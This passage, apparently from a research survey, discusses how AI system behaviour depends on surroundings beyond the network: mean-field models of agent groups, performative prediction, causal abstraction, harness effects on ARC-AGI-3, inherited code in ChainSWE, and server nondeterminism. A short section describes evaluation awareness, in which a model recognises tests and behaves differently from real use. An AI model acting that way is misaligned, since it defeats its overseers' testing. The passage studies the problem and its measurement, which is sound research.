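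The calculation assumes that *x*_t contains everything that affects the next step. If an airline's website stores past searches and raises its fares in response to them, the website's records belong in *x*_t even though the network never reads them. The calculation also assumes that *p* and *h* stay the same, which is no longer true once a provider replaces the network with a new version.

### Groups that respond to their own average

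For a hundred agents, the state of the loop would have to include every agent's prompt and memory. *Mean-field theory* avoids this by modelling each member of a large group as responding to an average over the others.

Suppose *N* agents repeatedly choose between two booking sites, A and B. In the first round they know nothing about one another, and each picks A with probability 0.5. Before each later round, the scaffold shows every agent the share *x* of the group that used A in the previous round, and each then picks A with probability *f*(*x*). We call *f* the agent's *response function*, and one can measure it by repeatedly showing a single agent different values of *x*.

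If the agents choose independently once they have seen *x*_t, the expected share in the next round is *f*(*x*_t). The actual share differs from it by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*), which is never more than 0.5/√*N*. That is 5 percentage points for a hundred agents and a twentieth of a point for a million. In a very large group one can ignore it and write

*x*_(t+1) = *f*(*x*_t).

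Now take an invented response function:

*f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³ + 0.8*x*²(1 − *x*)².

The first two terms are the probability that at least two of three randomly chosen members used A, so they describe an agent that follows the majority of a small sample. The last term adds a slight bias towards A, which is zero when the group is unanimous and largest, at 5 percentage points, when the group is evenly split.

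Starting from an even split, the share of agents using A rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.62, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.95, and soon nearly everyone uses A. Yet any agent tested alone, before it has heard about the others, picks each site half the time. The group has a *collective bias*, meaning that it tends to settle on one of several equally valid options more than its members' preferences, when first asked alone, would predict. The bias still comes from the individual agents, because each picks A 55 percent of the time when shown an evenly split group. Testing an agent without showing it a group cannot detect this.

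A *fixed point* is a share that reproduces itself, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*. To find the fixed points, rewrite the difference:

*f*(*x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)[2*x* − 1 + 0.8*x*(1 − *x*)].

This is zero at 0, at 1 and at about 0.404. Whether a group stays near a fixed point *x** depends on the slope of *f* there. If the share differs from *x** by a small amount *d*, it will differ by about *f*′(*x**) · *d* one round later. A slope between −1 and 1 shrinks the difference and makes the fixed point *stable*, while a slope above 1 or below −1 enlarges it. Here the slope is 0 at both ends and about 1.52 at 0.404. A very large group therefore ends up on A if it starts above 0.404 and on B if it starts below. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its *basin of attraction*.

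Smaller groups can miss the predicted outcome because the first round is random. In a group of 24, there is about a 15 percent chance that nine or fewer agents pick A, which puts the group in B's basin. The chance of starting there falls to about 3 percent in a group of 100 and to less than one in a billion in a group of 1,000. Later rounds are random too, so a small group near the boundary can still cross it in either direction.

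Without the last term, *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, and 0.50 is a fixed point with slope 1.5. An infinite group that started there would stay there, but a finite group won't, because its first round is rarely an exact tie and each round enlarges a small lead by about half. From 0.55 the expected path is 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.92, 0.98. Since A and B are equally likely to win, the response function explains why such a group becomes unanimous, but only the random draws explain why it chose B rather than A.

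The code that calls the agents matters as well. Suppose the busier site is slow, so agents avoid it, and their response function is *f*(*x*) = 0.5 − 2(*x* − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. If all agents of a large group choose at once, a share of 0.55 becomes 0.40, then 0.70, then 0.10, and after that the whole group jumps back and forth between the sites. If the agents instead choose one at a time, each seeing the latest share, then

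d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) − *x*,

where a unit of time is long enough for each agent to choose once on average. The share now settles at 0.5. Neither the network nor the response function has changed, only the schedule.

Agents with memories need more than one number. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, treat every possible memory as a separate state and track the share *x*_k of agents in each state *k*. Agents meet in random pairs, and the shares change according to

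d*x*_k/d*t* = −*x*_k + Σ_i Σ_j *x*_i *x*_j *P*_k(*i*, *j*),

where *P*_k(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. With two words to choose from and room for five past meetings, there are 1,365 states. The slope becomes a matrix of slopes, and the sign of its largest eigenvalue shows whether a fixed point is stable. Flint and colleagues found that this theory predicts what their large simulated groups do.

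This gives some support to explaining groups through the network. The response function comes from a single network, and once it has been measured, a short calculation gives the group's behaviour. But the measurement has to use the prompts that agents receive in the group, and the calculation requires facts about the scaffold, such as which agents see which others' choices, and when.

The reduction to one number fails if agents see different parts of the group, as on a social network where each agent sees only its own contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had to measure how agents respond to the number of contacts as well as to the share of them, and predictions that left out the number were inaccurate. The reduction also fails if the choices are not independent given *x*. If a server outage makes half the agents fall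 back on the same default, for example, adding more agents does not average out the error.

### Models that change their own data

So far the network has stayed fixed while its inputs changed, but developers also retrain models on new data, which earlier versions of the model may have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

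Let θ be the model's parameters, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when people use the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong the model is on a data point *z*. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that this one brings about:

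θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, but the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable value, 0.25. When *X* = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75 percent, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83 percent when the true probability is 77 percent. Although miscalibrated, it has a slightly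 lower average loss (0.183 against 0.1875) because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

Retraining does not always converge. In the main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, ε now bounds how far the data shift for a given change in θ, β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes as θ or the data change, and γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. This condition plays the same role as a slope below 1 in the mean-field example.

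Dropping any of the theorem's conditions can break the result. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast puts the chance of a jam at 50 percent or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 100 percent empties the road, and retraining on the empty road gives a forecast of 0 percent, which produces a jam. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable model exists. A tiny change in the forecast around 50 percent makes the data jump, so no finite ε can bound how strongly the data respond. In another of the paper's examples, the data respond smoothly and a stable model exists, but the loss is linear and so has no curvature (γ = 0). Retraining from any starting point except the stable model then alternates between two extremes.

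Neural networks don't usually meet the curvature condition, because their loss has many valleys as a function of the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the function the network computes instead of on its weights. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, retraining can reach stability for neural networks too, and one variant of it adds a penalty to prevent large jumps between versions. The stable model is close to the optimal one when the data respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that in general a stable model can have a very high performative risk, and that retraining leads only to stability.

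The theory also requires *D* to stay the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is unlikely where users gradually learn how a system behaves, or where its memory keeps growing. *D* also depends on what people do with the predictions. If the bank kept its model but charged everyone the same interest rate, the self-fulfilling defaults would disappear, and a different model would be stable. Examining the weights alone therefore cannot establish that a model is performatively stable.

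### Coarse accounts that survive intervention

The mean-field equation leaves out the individual agents and keeps only the share. *Causal abstraction* offers a test of whether a coarse account like this one is faithful to the detailed system. It needs a detailed causal model, with a variable for each agent's choice, and a coarse one, with a variable for the share. A map τ turns every detailed state into a coarse state, in this case by counting. A second map ω turns each intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model passes if, for every intervention *i* under consideration,

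τ(detailed model after *i*) = coarse model after ω(*i*).

In other words, intervening and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then intervening. If the models involve chance, the equation compares probability distributions.

Suppose someone forces 60 of 100 agents to use site A for one round. If every agent sees only the share, the expected share in the next round is *f*(0.6), or about 0.69, no matter which 60 are forced. Now suppose the agents look only at ten prominent members and copy them when they are unanimous. If the 60 include all ten, everyone uses A in the next round. If the 60 include none of them and all ten use B, everyone uses B. The share was 0.6 in both cases, so no equation based on the share alone can be right. An account based on the share among the ten prominent members would predict both outcomes correctly.

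Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a general condition for replacing individual variables with averages. In their setup, each of *m* later quantities is a weighted sum of *n* earlier ones plus noise, *Y*_i = Σ_j *a*_ij *X*_j + *V*_i. The condition is that every *X*_j has the same total influence *a*, meaning that every column of the weights adds up to *a*. The averages then satisfy *Ȳ* = (*an*/*m*)*X̄* + *V̄*. The condition fails when some agents have many more followers than others, because those agents have more total influence.

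The answer also depends on which interventions one allows. In another example, a campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model with three group totals and a winner correctly predicts the effect of showing or withholding either advertisement. But it has no counterpart for the intervention "make voter 3 vote yes", which leaves the group's total undetermined. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such an intervention as only a partial intervention on a coarse variable. Similarly, a model of a group of AI agents that includes only totals may correctly predict the effect of giving every agent a new system prompt, but not the effect of replacing one agent's message.

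The test becomes worthless if it allows too few interventions. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible starting condition. They therefore propose stricter definitions, including one in which τ determines which interventions count and how they correspond, so nobody can choose a convenient ω afterwards.

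Researchers already apply causal abstraction to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, with each coarse variable standing for a cluster of low-level ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) says it can provide a "gold standard kind of interpretability". The definition also allows the detailed model to be a scaffold with its tools or a group of agents.

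*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a simulated epidemic. Each agent occupies a cell in a grid and is susceptible, infected or recovered. Infection spreads between neighbouring cells. The coarse model, or *surrogate*, tracks only the number of agents in each condition. An exact match is unrealistic for such systems, so the paper measures an *abstraction error*, the average mismatch between the two sides of the equation over the interventions that a policymaker cares about.

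They trained one set of surrogates on runs without lockdowns and another on a mixture of runs with and without them. For the best type of surrogate, the version trained without lockdowns had a lower mean squared error on new runs without lockdowns (0.25 versus 0.36) but a much higher error on mixed runs (1.85 versus 0.34). In one example, it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, although in the simulator the lockdown sharply reduced them. A coarse account that fits a system's ordinary behaviour better can therefore be much worse at predicting the effects of a change.

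Causal abstraction has two gaps as a standard for system-level explanations. First, the average error can be low while the error for one important intervention is high, as Dyer and colleagues note of their own measure. Second, an account can pass the test without being understandable. Their best surrogate combines textbook epidemic equations with a neural network, so its predictions improved partly because of a component that itself needs explaining. The test can rule out a misleading account, but it does not ensure the brevity and insight that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask of a good explanation.

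### Effects that run through other agents

An equation for the group does not show how much one action mattered in a particular run. A natural way to find out is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but this can mislead when there are several agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a medical example. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it, and the patient did badly. The patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. This does not show that E was the better treatment, because E might have alarmed the clinician, who would then have overridden it with something that worked.

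To separate these possibilities, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the *agent-specific effect* of an action, which is the part of its effect that runs through chosen other agents. The definition compares three versions of the same run:

1. The AI recommends E and everyone reacts naturally. Note what the clinician does at each later step.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. Note what the AI does at each later step.
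3. The AI recommends C and repeats its own later actions from version 2, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of recovery in version 3 minus the result in the real run, which is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise. Suppose the patient did not recover in the real run, but would have recovered with probability 0.8 after a recommendation of E, and recovers with probability 0.6 in version 3. The total effect is 0.8, and the effect through the clinician is 0.6. The remaining 0.2 can include interaction between the two routes as well as the medical benefit of E. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) develops a formula that splits the total effect into a part through the agents' later actions and a part through changes in the environment, such as the patient's condition.

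An older method, the path-specific effect, follows chosen arrows in a causal diagram and compares only two versions of events. It goes wrong if, for example, the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. The AI's first treatment affects the patient's condition and therefore what the clinician does later, but the most obvious path-specific measure gives an effect of zero. Adding the missing arrow can produce a nonzero effect "through the clinician" even when the clinician never overrides anything.

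Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure in a sepsis simulator with computer-generated policies for both the AI and the clinician. From runs in which treatment failed, they selected alternative actions that would very probably have changed the result. The effect through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, since a more trusting clinician overrides the AI less often, but it was still large at a trust level of 0.6. At that level, close to 40 percent of the AI's actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In such cases, judging the AI's recommendation by its total effect would credit it with what the clinician did.

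Ordinary records do not determine these numbers. Suppose the clinician overrides half of all C recommendations and half of all E recommendations. The clinician may be in a cautious mood half the time and override everything then. Or they may have two moods, each half the time, and override only C in one and only E in the other. Both explanations produce the same statistics. But if the clinician accepted C on Tuesday, they would also have accepted E under the first explanation and overridden it under the second.

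Triantafyllou and colleagues close this gap with an assumption called *noise monotonicity*. It requires that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher draw of the random factor never leads to a lower value, whatever the circumstances. This excludes the second story. They also assume that the random factors behind different variables are independent and that causes never run in a circle. Ordering events in time removes most circles, because a reply comes after the message it answers. The independence assumption is less safe for AI agents that share a server, unless the causal model includes the server's faults as a variable.

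The order itself can be wrong, and in a test with six agents moving through a small graph, where the correct order of the moves was known, some wrong orders led to large errors. Exactly reversing the correct order did little harm, as did small mistakes about the agents' policies. Language-model agents act by writing messages, and free text has no obvious order from low to high. The assumption is therefore hard to justify for them from records alone, although an engineer who can replay a run with its original random draws may not need it.

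## Experiments that keep the network fixed and change its surroundings

In theory, the surroundings of a fixed network can determine what it does. Researchers can measure how much they matter in real AI systems by keeping the weights the same, changing one thing outside them and comparing the results. If the behaviour differs, someone could still argue that a perfect explanation of the network would have predicted the difference from the new input text. This argument is weaker when only part of the change reaches the network, and it fails when none of it does.

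### The same claim from a different speaker

Chat software divides a network's input into messages and labels each with a role, such as user, tool or assistant. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how readily a model points out a mistake. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's own written reasoning and kept only the problems in which the agent continued without correcting it. They then told the agent to check its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In some runs they added nothing else. In others they also repeated the false claim verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. The original claim stayed in place, so the experiment varied the label on the copy.

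The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 problems each, and used nine models from 2024 and 2025. Another language model judged whether the agent had explicitly rejected the false claim. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label, such as a user message, memory entry or tool output, raised the rejection rate significantly, and the most effective label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. In one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false claim when told only to check its reasoning, but did so 93 percent of the time when the claim also appeared as a user message. In arithmetic, a memory entry raised the same model's rate by 87 points, while a tool output raised it by only 3. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the models already rejected most false claims without an outside label.

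When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the agent's own reasoning, the rejection rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. This suggests that the gain does not come simply from repeating the claim. They also varied how the second copy was presented to Qwen2.5-72B. The model rejected 17 percent of false claims without a second copy, 33 percent when the copy was in square brackets, 40 percent when it was between neutral tags, and 70 percent when it was a memory entry in a system message. Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for about 23 points of the gain, and the memory label for the other 30.

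The agents often worked out the correct answer without explicitly rejecting the false claim. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the final answers, though with 30 problems per comparison, the tests could have missed a moderate effect. The labels' effect on explicit rejection also doesn't appear in every model. In a small additional test, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rejected the false claim every time in every condition.

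Labels can also affect whether a model adopts an error. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83 percent of the time when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3 percent of the time when it came from outside. Adoption of a false memory entry rose from 3 to 70 percent when a single sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

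Role labels and instructions are part of the input, so a complete model-level explanation would predict all these results, but nobody has one yet. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the network's last layer, and it was no better than a simple baseline at predicting which claims the model would reject. They hypothesize that training gives models much practice in answering other people's claims and little in disputing their own reasoning, but they did not test this by changing the training. The scaffold's code sets the label for a stored note or another agent's message.

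### The record of earlier rounds

The content of an agent's memory can matter as much as its label. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two or three agents running on the same network play repeated games. Cooperation benefits everyone, but each player can gain by defecting. In the trust game, two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator can earn 20. The prompt lists the results of recent rounds and gives the chance of another round as 99 percent.

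Longer lists of past rounds in the prompt reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51 percent of the time when the prompt listed two rounds, but less than 10 percent of the time when it listed eighty. The cause could be the length of the prompt or the defections recorded in it. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the list at eighty rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, keeping only the two most recent real ones. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested this way. One model's rate rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent, according to the summary in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026).

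So the length of the prompt cannot be the main cause. But the edit is drastic. A partner who appears to have cooperated 78 times gives a player good reason to cooperate, so the result does not show that the agents had misread the real history. The rate also covers many rounds of live play, so it reflects each agent's reaction both to the list and to a partner who has become more cooperative.

Because the edited list is text, a model-level explanation could predict the next move from it. Explaining why the unedited list contained so many defections requires tracing the earlier rounds, in which each agent's moves became part of the other's input, and knowing how the scaffold is set up. In one test, an agent that saw two past rounds played the trust game against one that saw eighty. Both agents ran on Llama-4-Scout, but the one with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often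 than its partner.

An instruction to reason can matter even more. With eighty rounds listed, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it had to answer at once, but only 6.9 percent of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. This is an extreme case, from the game in which reasoning reduced that model's cooperation most. The instruction changes little of the prompt, but it causes the network to write several sentences that it then reads before choosing. Predicting the choice requires following the network through that whole text.

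The network is also part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a small adapter for Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from a different game. The adapter raised the model's cooperation in the trust game from 35 to 100 percent, with the game, the prompt and the eighty-round memory unchanged. So a long memory reduces cooperation only in combination with certain networks.

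### What the scaffold keeps between steps

A scaffold also controls how much of an agent's earlier thinking is fed back into its network. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, its organiser, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

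The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation grows too long it applies *compaction*, which condenses the earlier part so that the model can continue. The two best scores also come from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

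| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The model scores at least 35 points higher with the Adapter than with the Standard harness in every row. Changing the reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Adapter. The effect of more reasoning on this model's score therefore depends on what the harness does with the reasoning afterwards.

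OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

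OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion. These tests do not measure the effects of the two features separately, because the Adapter includes both. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, so retained reasoning is probably not the only cause.

Ignoring the harness can make progress between models look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 percent. Astra still scores far higher, but part of the advertised gain came from the surrounding software.

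The harnesses work by giving the network different inputs, so a model-level explanation could in principle account for the difference between them. But the evaluators at ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the Adapter preserves, so they do not have the complete input. Each move also changes what the network sees next, so predicting a score requires following entire games.

Another harness gave Astra a protected environment in which to run its own code, so part of the work happened outside the network. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, and another to check the predictions against what happened. An explanation of the network might show why it wrote the route finder and relied on its answer, but the route came from running the program. ARC Prize therefore treats these results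 as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Work left by earlier tasks

An agent's earlier work can become part of its surroundings. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, and the fixes within a chain change some of the same code. In one condition, the agent started each bug with the correct fixes for all earlier bugs already installed. In the other, it continued from whatever its own earlier attempts had left behind. In both conditions, it started a fresh conversation for each bug.

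The average success rate per bug was 58.9 percent when the earlier fixes were correct and 36.5 percent when the agent inherited its own work. The averages cover seven models, each with three ways of managing long conversations, and the rate fell in all 21 combinations. The two conditions don't yet differ at the first bug in each chain, because no earlier work exists, and GPT-5.5 fixed 61 percent of first bugs in one condition and 63 percent in the other. It fixed 28 percent of third bugs when starting from its own code and 76 percent when starting from correct code, so later bugs were not harder in themselves.

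By contrast, the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell only from 20 to 17 percent. This fits the same explanation, because an agent that fixes every bug correctly leaves little damage to affect its later work.

Jin and colleagues then looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them, or 48 percent, the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute these failures to the inherited code. Some may have happened by chance, since an agent that fixes a bug once can fail on another attempt. The tests also sometimes require details that nobody could infer from the bug descriptions.

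In one case from a project called MONAI, an earlier omission caused a later failure. The correct fix for a bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the description named. When it reached a later bug, it edited the right file correctly, but a test still failed because the three earlier changes were missing. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, omissions like this outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

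Here a model-level explanation can draw on the network's complete input and still miss the cause of the failure. The network receives only the bug description, the files that the agent opens and the output of the commands it runs. If the agent never opens the unfinished files, nothing in the network's input reveals the problem. A researcher could explain every edit from that input, and find every edit sensible, but would need the rest of the code and the test to predict that the test would fail.

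Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next raised average success only from 36.5 to 36.9 percent, although GPT-5.5 gained almost 5 points. By contrast, editing the record greatly changed the agents' behaviour in the trust game, where past rounds affect later ones only through the agents' record of them. Bad code stays in the project whatever the agent remembers.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude from this difference that, in general, editing what an agent sees while leaving the world as it is measures only the effect of what it sees. If the travel agent has bought the wrong ticket, deleting the purchase from its notes leaves the booking in place, a mismatch that might never arise in normal use. To measure the full effect of the mistake, an experimenter has to return to a point before the purchase, or change both the notes and the booking. Doing this reliably requires restoring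 the whole system to an earlier state, which is a separate technical problem.

Whether compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, helps an agent depends partly on what the scaffold would otherwise have kept. It seemed to help in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where the alternative was to lose old messages altogether. In the coding experiments, the alternative was to keep the full conversation. Inherited code reduced success per bug by 33 percent on average when the agent kept that conversation, and by 40 percent when the scaffold used compaction.

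### How busy the server is

At temperature zero the sampler always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, even when users run a model on their own hardware. A common explanation is that graphics processors perform many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, argues that this is the wrong culprit. On a graphics processor, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time. The lab traces the variation to other people's requests:

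1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together in a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
2. Running the network involves adding up long lists of numbers, and the software divides this work among processor cores according to the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up whole lists. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a list between several cores and combine their subtotals.
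3. The order of addition affects the result because the computer rounds as it goes. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Then 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.
4. These differences slightly change the scores of possible next tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, the other one may come out ahead. The sampler adds it to the text, and from then on the network is working from a different input.

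To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two consistent versions took 42.

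Batch size is an exception to the argument that nothing else in the system can affect the next action once the network's input text is fixed. The argument holds for the mathematical function that the weights define, but a server only approximates that function, and the error depends on the batch. Because batch size isn't part of the network's input, an explanation based only on the weights and the prompt can't predict which answer a particular user will get. Studying the network can still show where two tokens are so nearly tied that a small error could change the answer. Someone who also knew the software, the hardware and the batch at every step could reproduce the answer exactly.

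Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but the same mechanism could matter more if an agent were almost equally likely to book a flight or ask the user first. The lab's test does not show how often agents face such close choices. Servers can also have faults beyond this normal variation, and some of these have affected released products.

### Tests and real use

Developers test a model hoping that it will behave the same way in real use. But a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. The model can recognize a test only from clues in its input, such as invented company names, a suspiciously tidy folder or a dilemma that looks designed to tempt it. A model-level explanation can therefore in principle cover evaluation awareness too, as long as it includes the inputs from real use.

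An experiment on evaluation awareness would keep the task the same and vary only the clues that it is a test. This is harder than changing a role label. Making a fake company more realistic may also make the task longer or the stakes seem higher, and the researcher may not know which details the model uses to recognise a test. Measurements inside the network can help. A probe might show that the activations differ between tests and real requests, and an intervention could then show whether changing that information changes the model's behaviour.

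If a model behaves differently in a test than in use, that does not establish evaluation awareness, because the two settings usually differ in other ways too. OpenAI points out that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness lacked two features that its own products use. A model may do worse in such a test only because it has lost its earlier reasoning, whether or not it recognises the test. To rule this out, researchers would have to match the scaffold, tools and memory before comparing behaviour.

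### Groups and long deployments

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, but several things often change together in a deployed system. Users learn what the system can do, its memory fills up, and the company updates the tools and the prompt. Researchers cannot simply add up effects measured one at a time, as the table of Astra's scores shows. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations.

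The experiments are also short compared with months of use. The longest chain in Jin and colleagues' collection has five bugs, and too few chains have more than three to estimate success at each later position. The results don't show whether an agent that maintains a project for a year would keep getting worse, level off or eventually repair its earlier mistakes. The chains also leave out human programmers, who might notice a bad fix before the next task begins.

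Experiments with one agent are even less informative about groups. As with the two booking sites, knowing how an agent responds to one fixed input is not enough to predict where a group of such agents will settle. Liu and colleagues let agents influence one another, but only two or three at a time.

Agents that share a server or a database can also fail together. Suppose server faults make each of a hundred agents book the wrong flight on 2 percent of days. If the faults affect agents independently, about two agents will be wrong on a typical day. If each fault affects every agent at once, all hundred will be wrong on about one day in fifty, and none will be wrong on the other days. Testing a single agent would show a 2 percent error rate in both cases.

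## Controlled experiments on groups of interacting models

The most direct way to learn what a group of agents will settle on is to run the group. In the simplest experiments, researchers give many copies of one model a choice between equally good options. If the copies keep agreeing on the same option, the cause must be how the model responds, how the agents interact, or both.

### Agreeing on a name

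The *naming game* is a standard experiment on how conventions form. Two members of a group each pick a name for something without seeing the other's pick. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't, and then the experimenter draws another pair. Players get no points for group-wide agreement, yet groups of human volunteers can end up with a shared name.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the volunteers with language models. In the main experiment, 24 agents running on the same model chose among ten letters. At each step, the scaffold drew two agents at random and sent each a prompt containing the payoffs (100 points for a match, minus 50 for a mismatch), the ten letters in random order, and a record of the agent's last five rounds (its choices, its partners' choices and the points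 it had earned). The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and did not mention a group or that the partner changed from round to round.

The experiment used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. With each model, the agents all ended up using the same letter. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer than the others. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

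Agreement alone is not very surprising, since agents that repeat whatever worked last time tend to become alike. The letter they agree on is more informative. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A before they had any history, and the group settled on A. In that case, the group's choice follows directly from its members' individual preferences.

To rule this out, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and collected 5,000 to 10,000 first choices from each model. None of the four models differed significantly from an even split, though one came close to significance (p = 0.068). They then ran 40 groups per model, and the groups still showed a collective bias, settling on one letter more often than the other.

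### How neutral agents make a biased group

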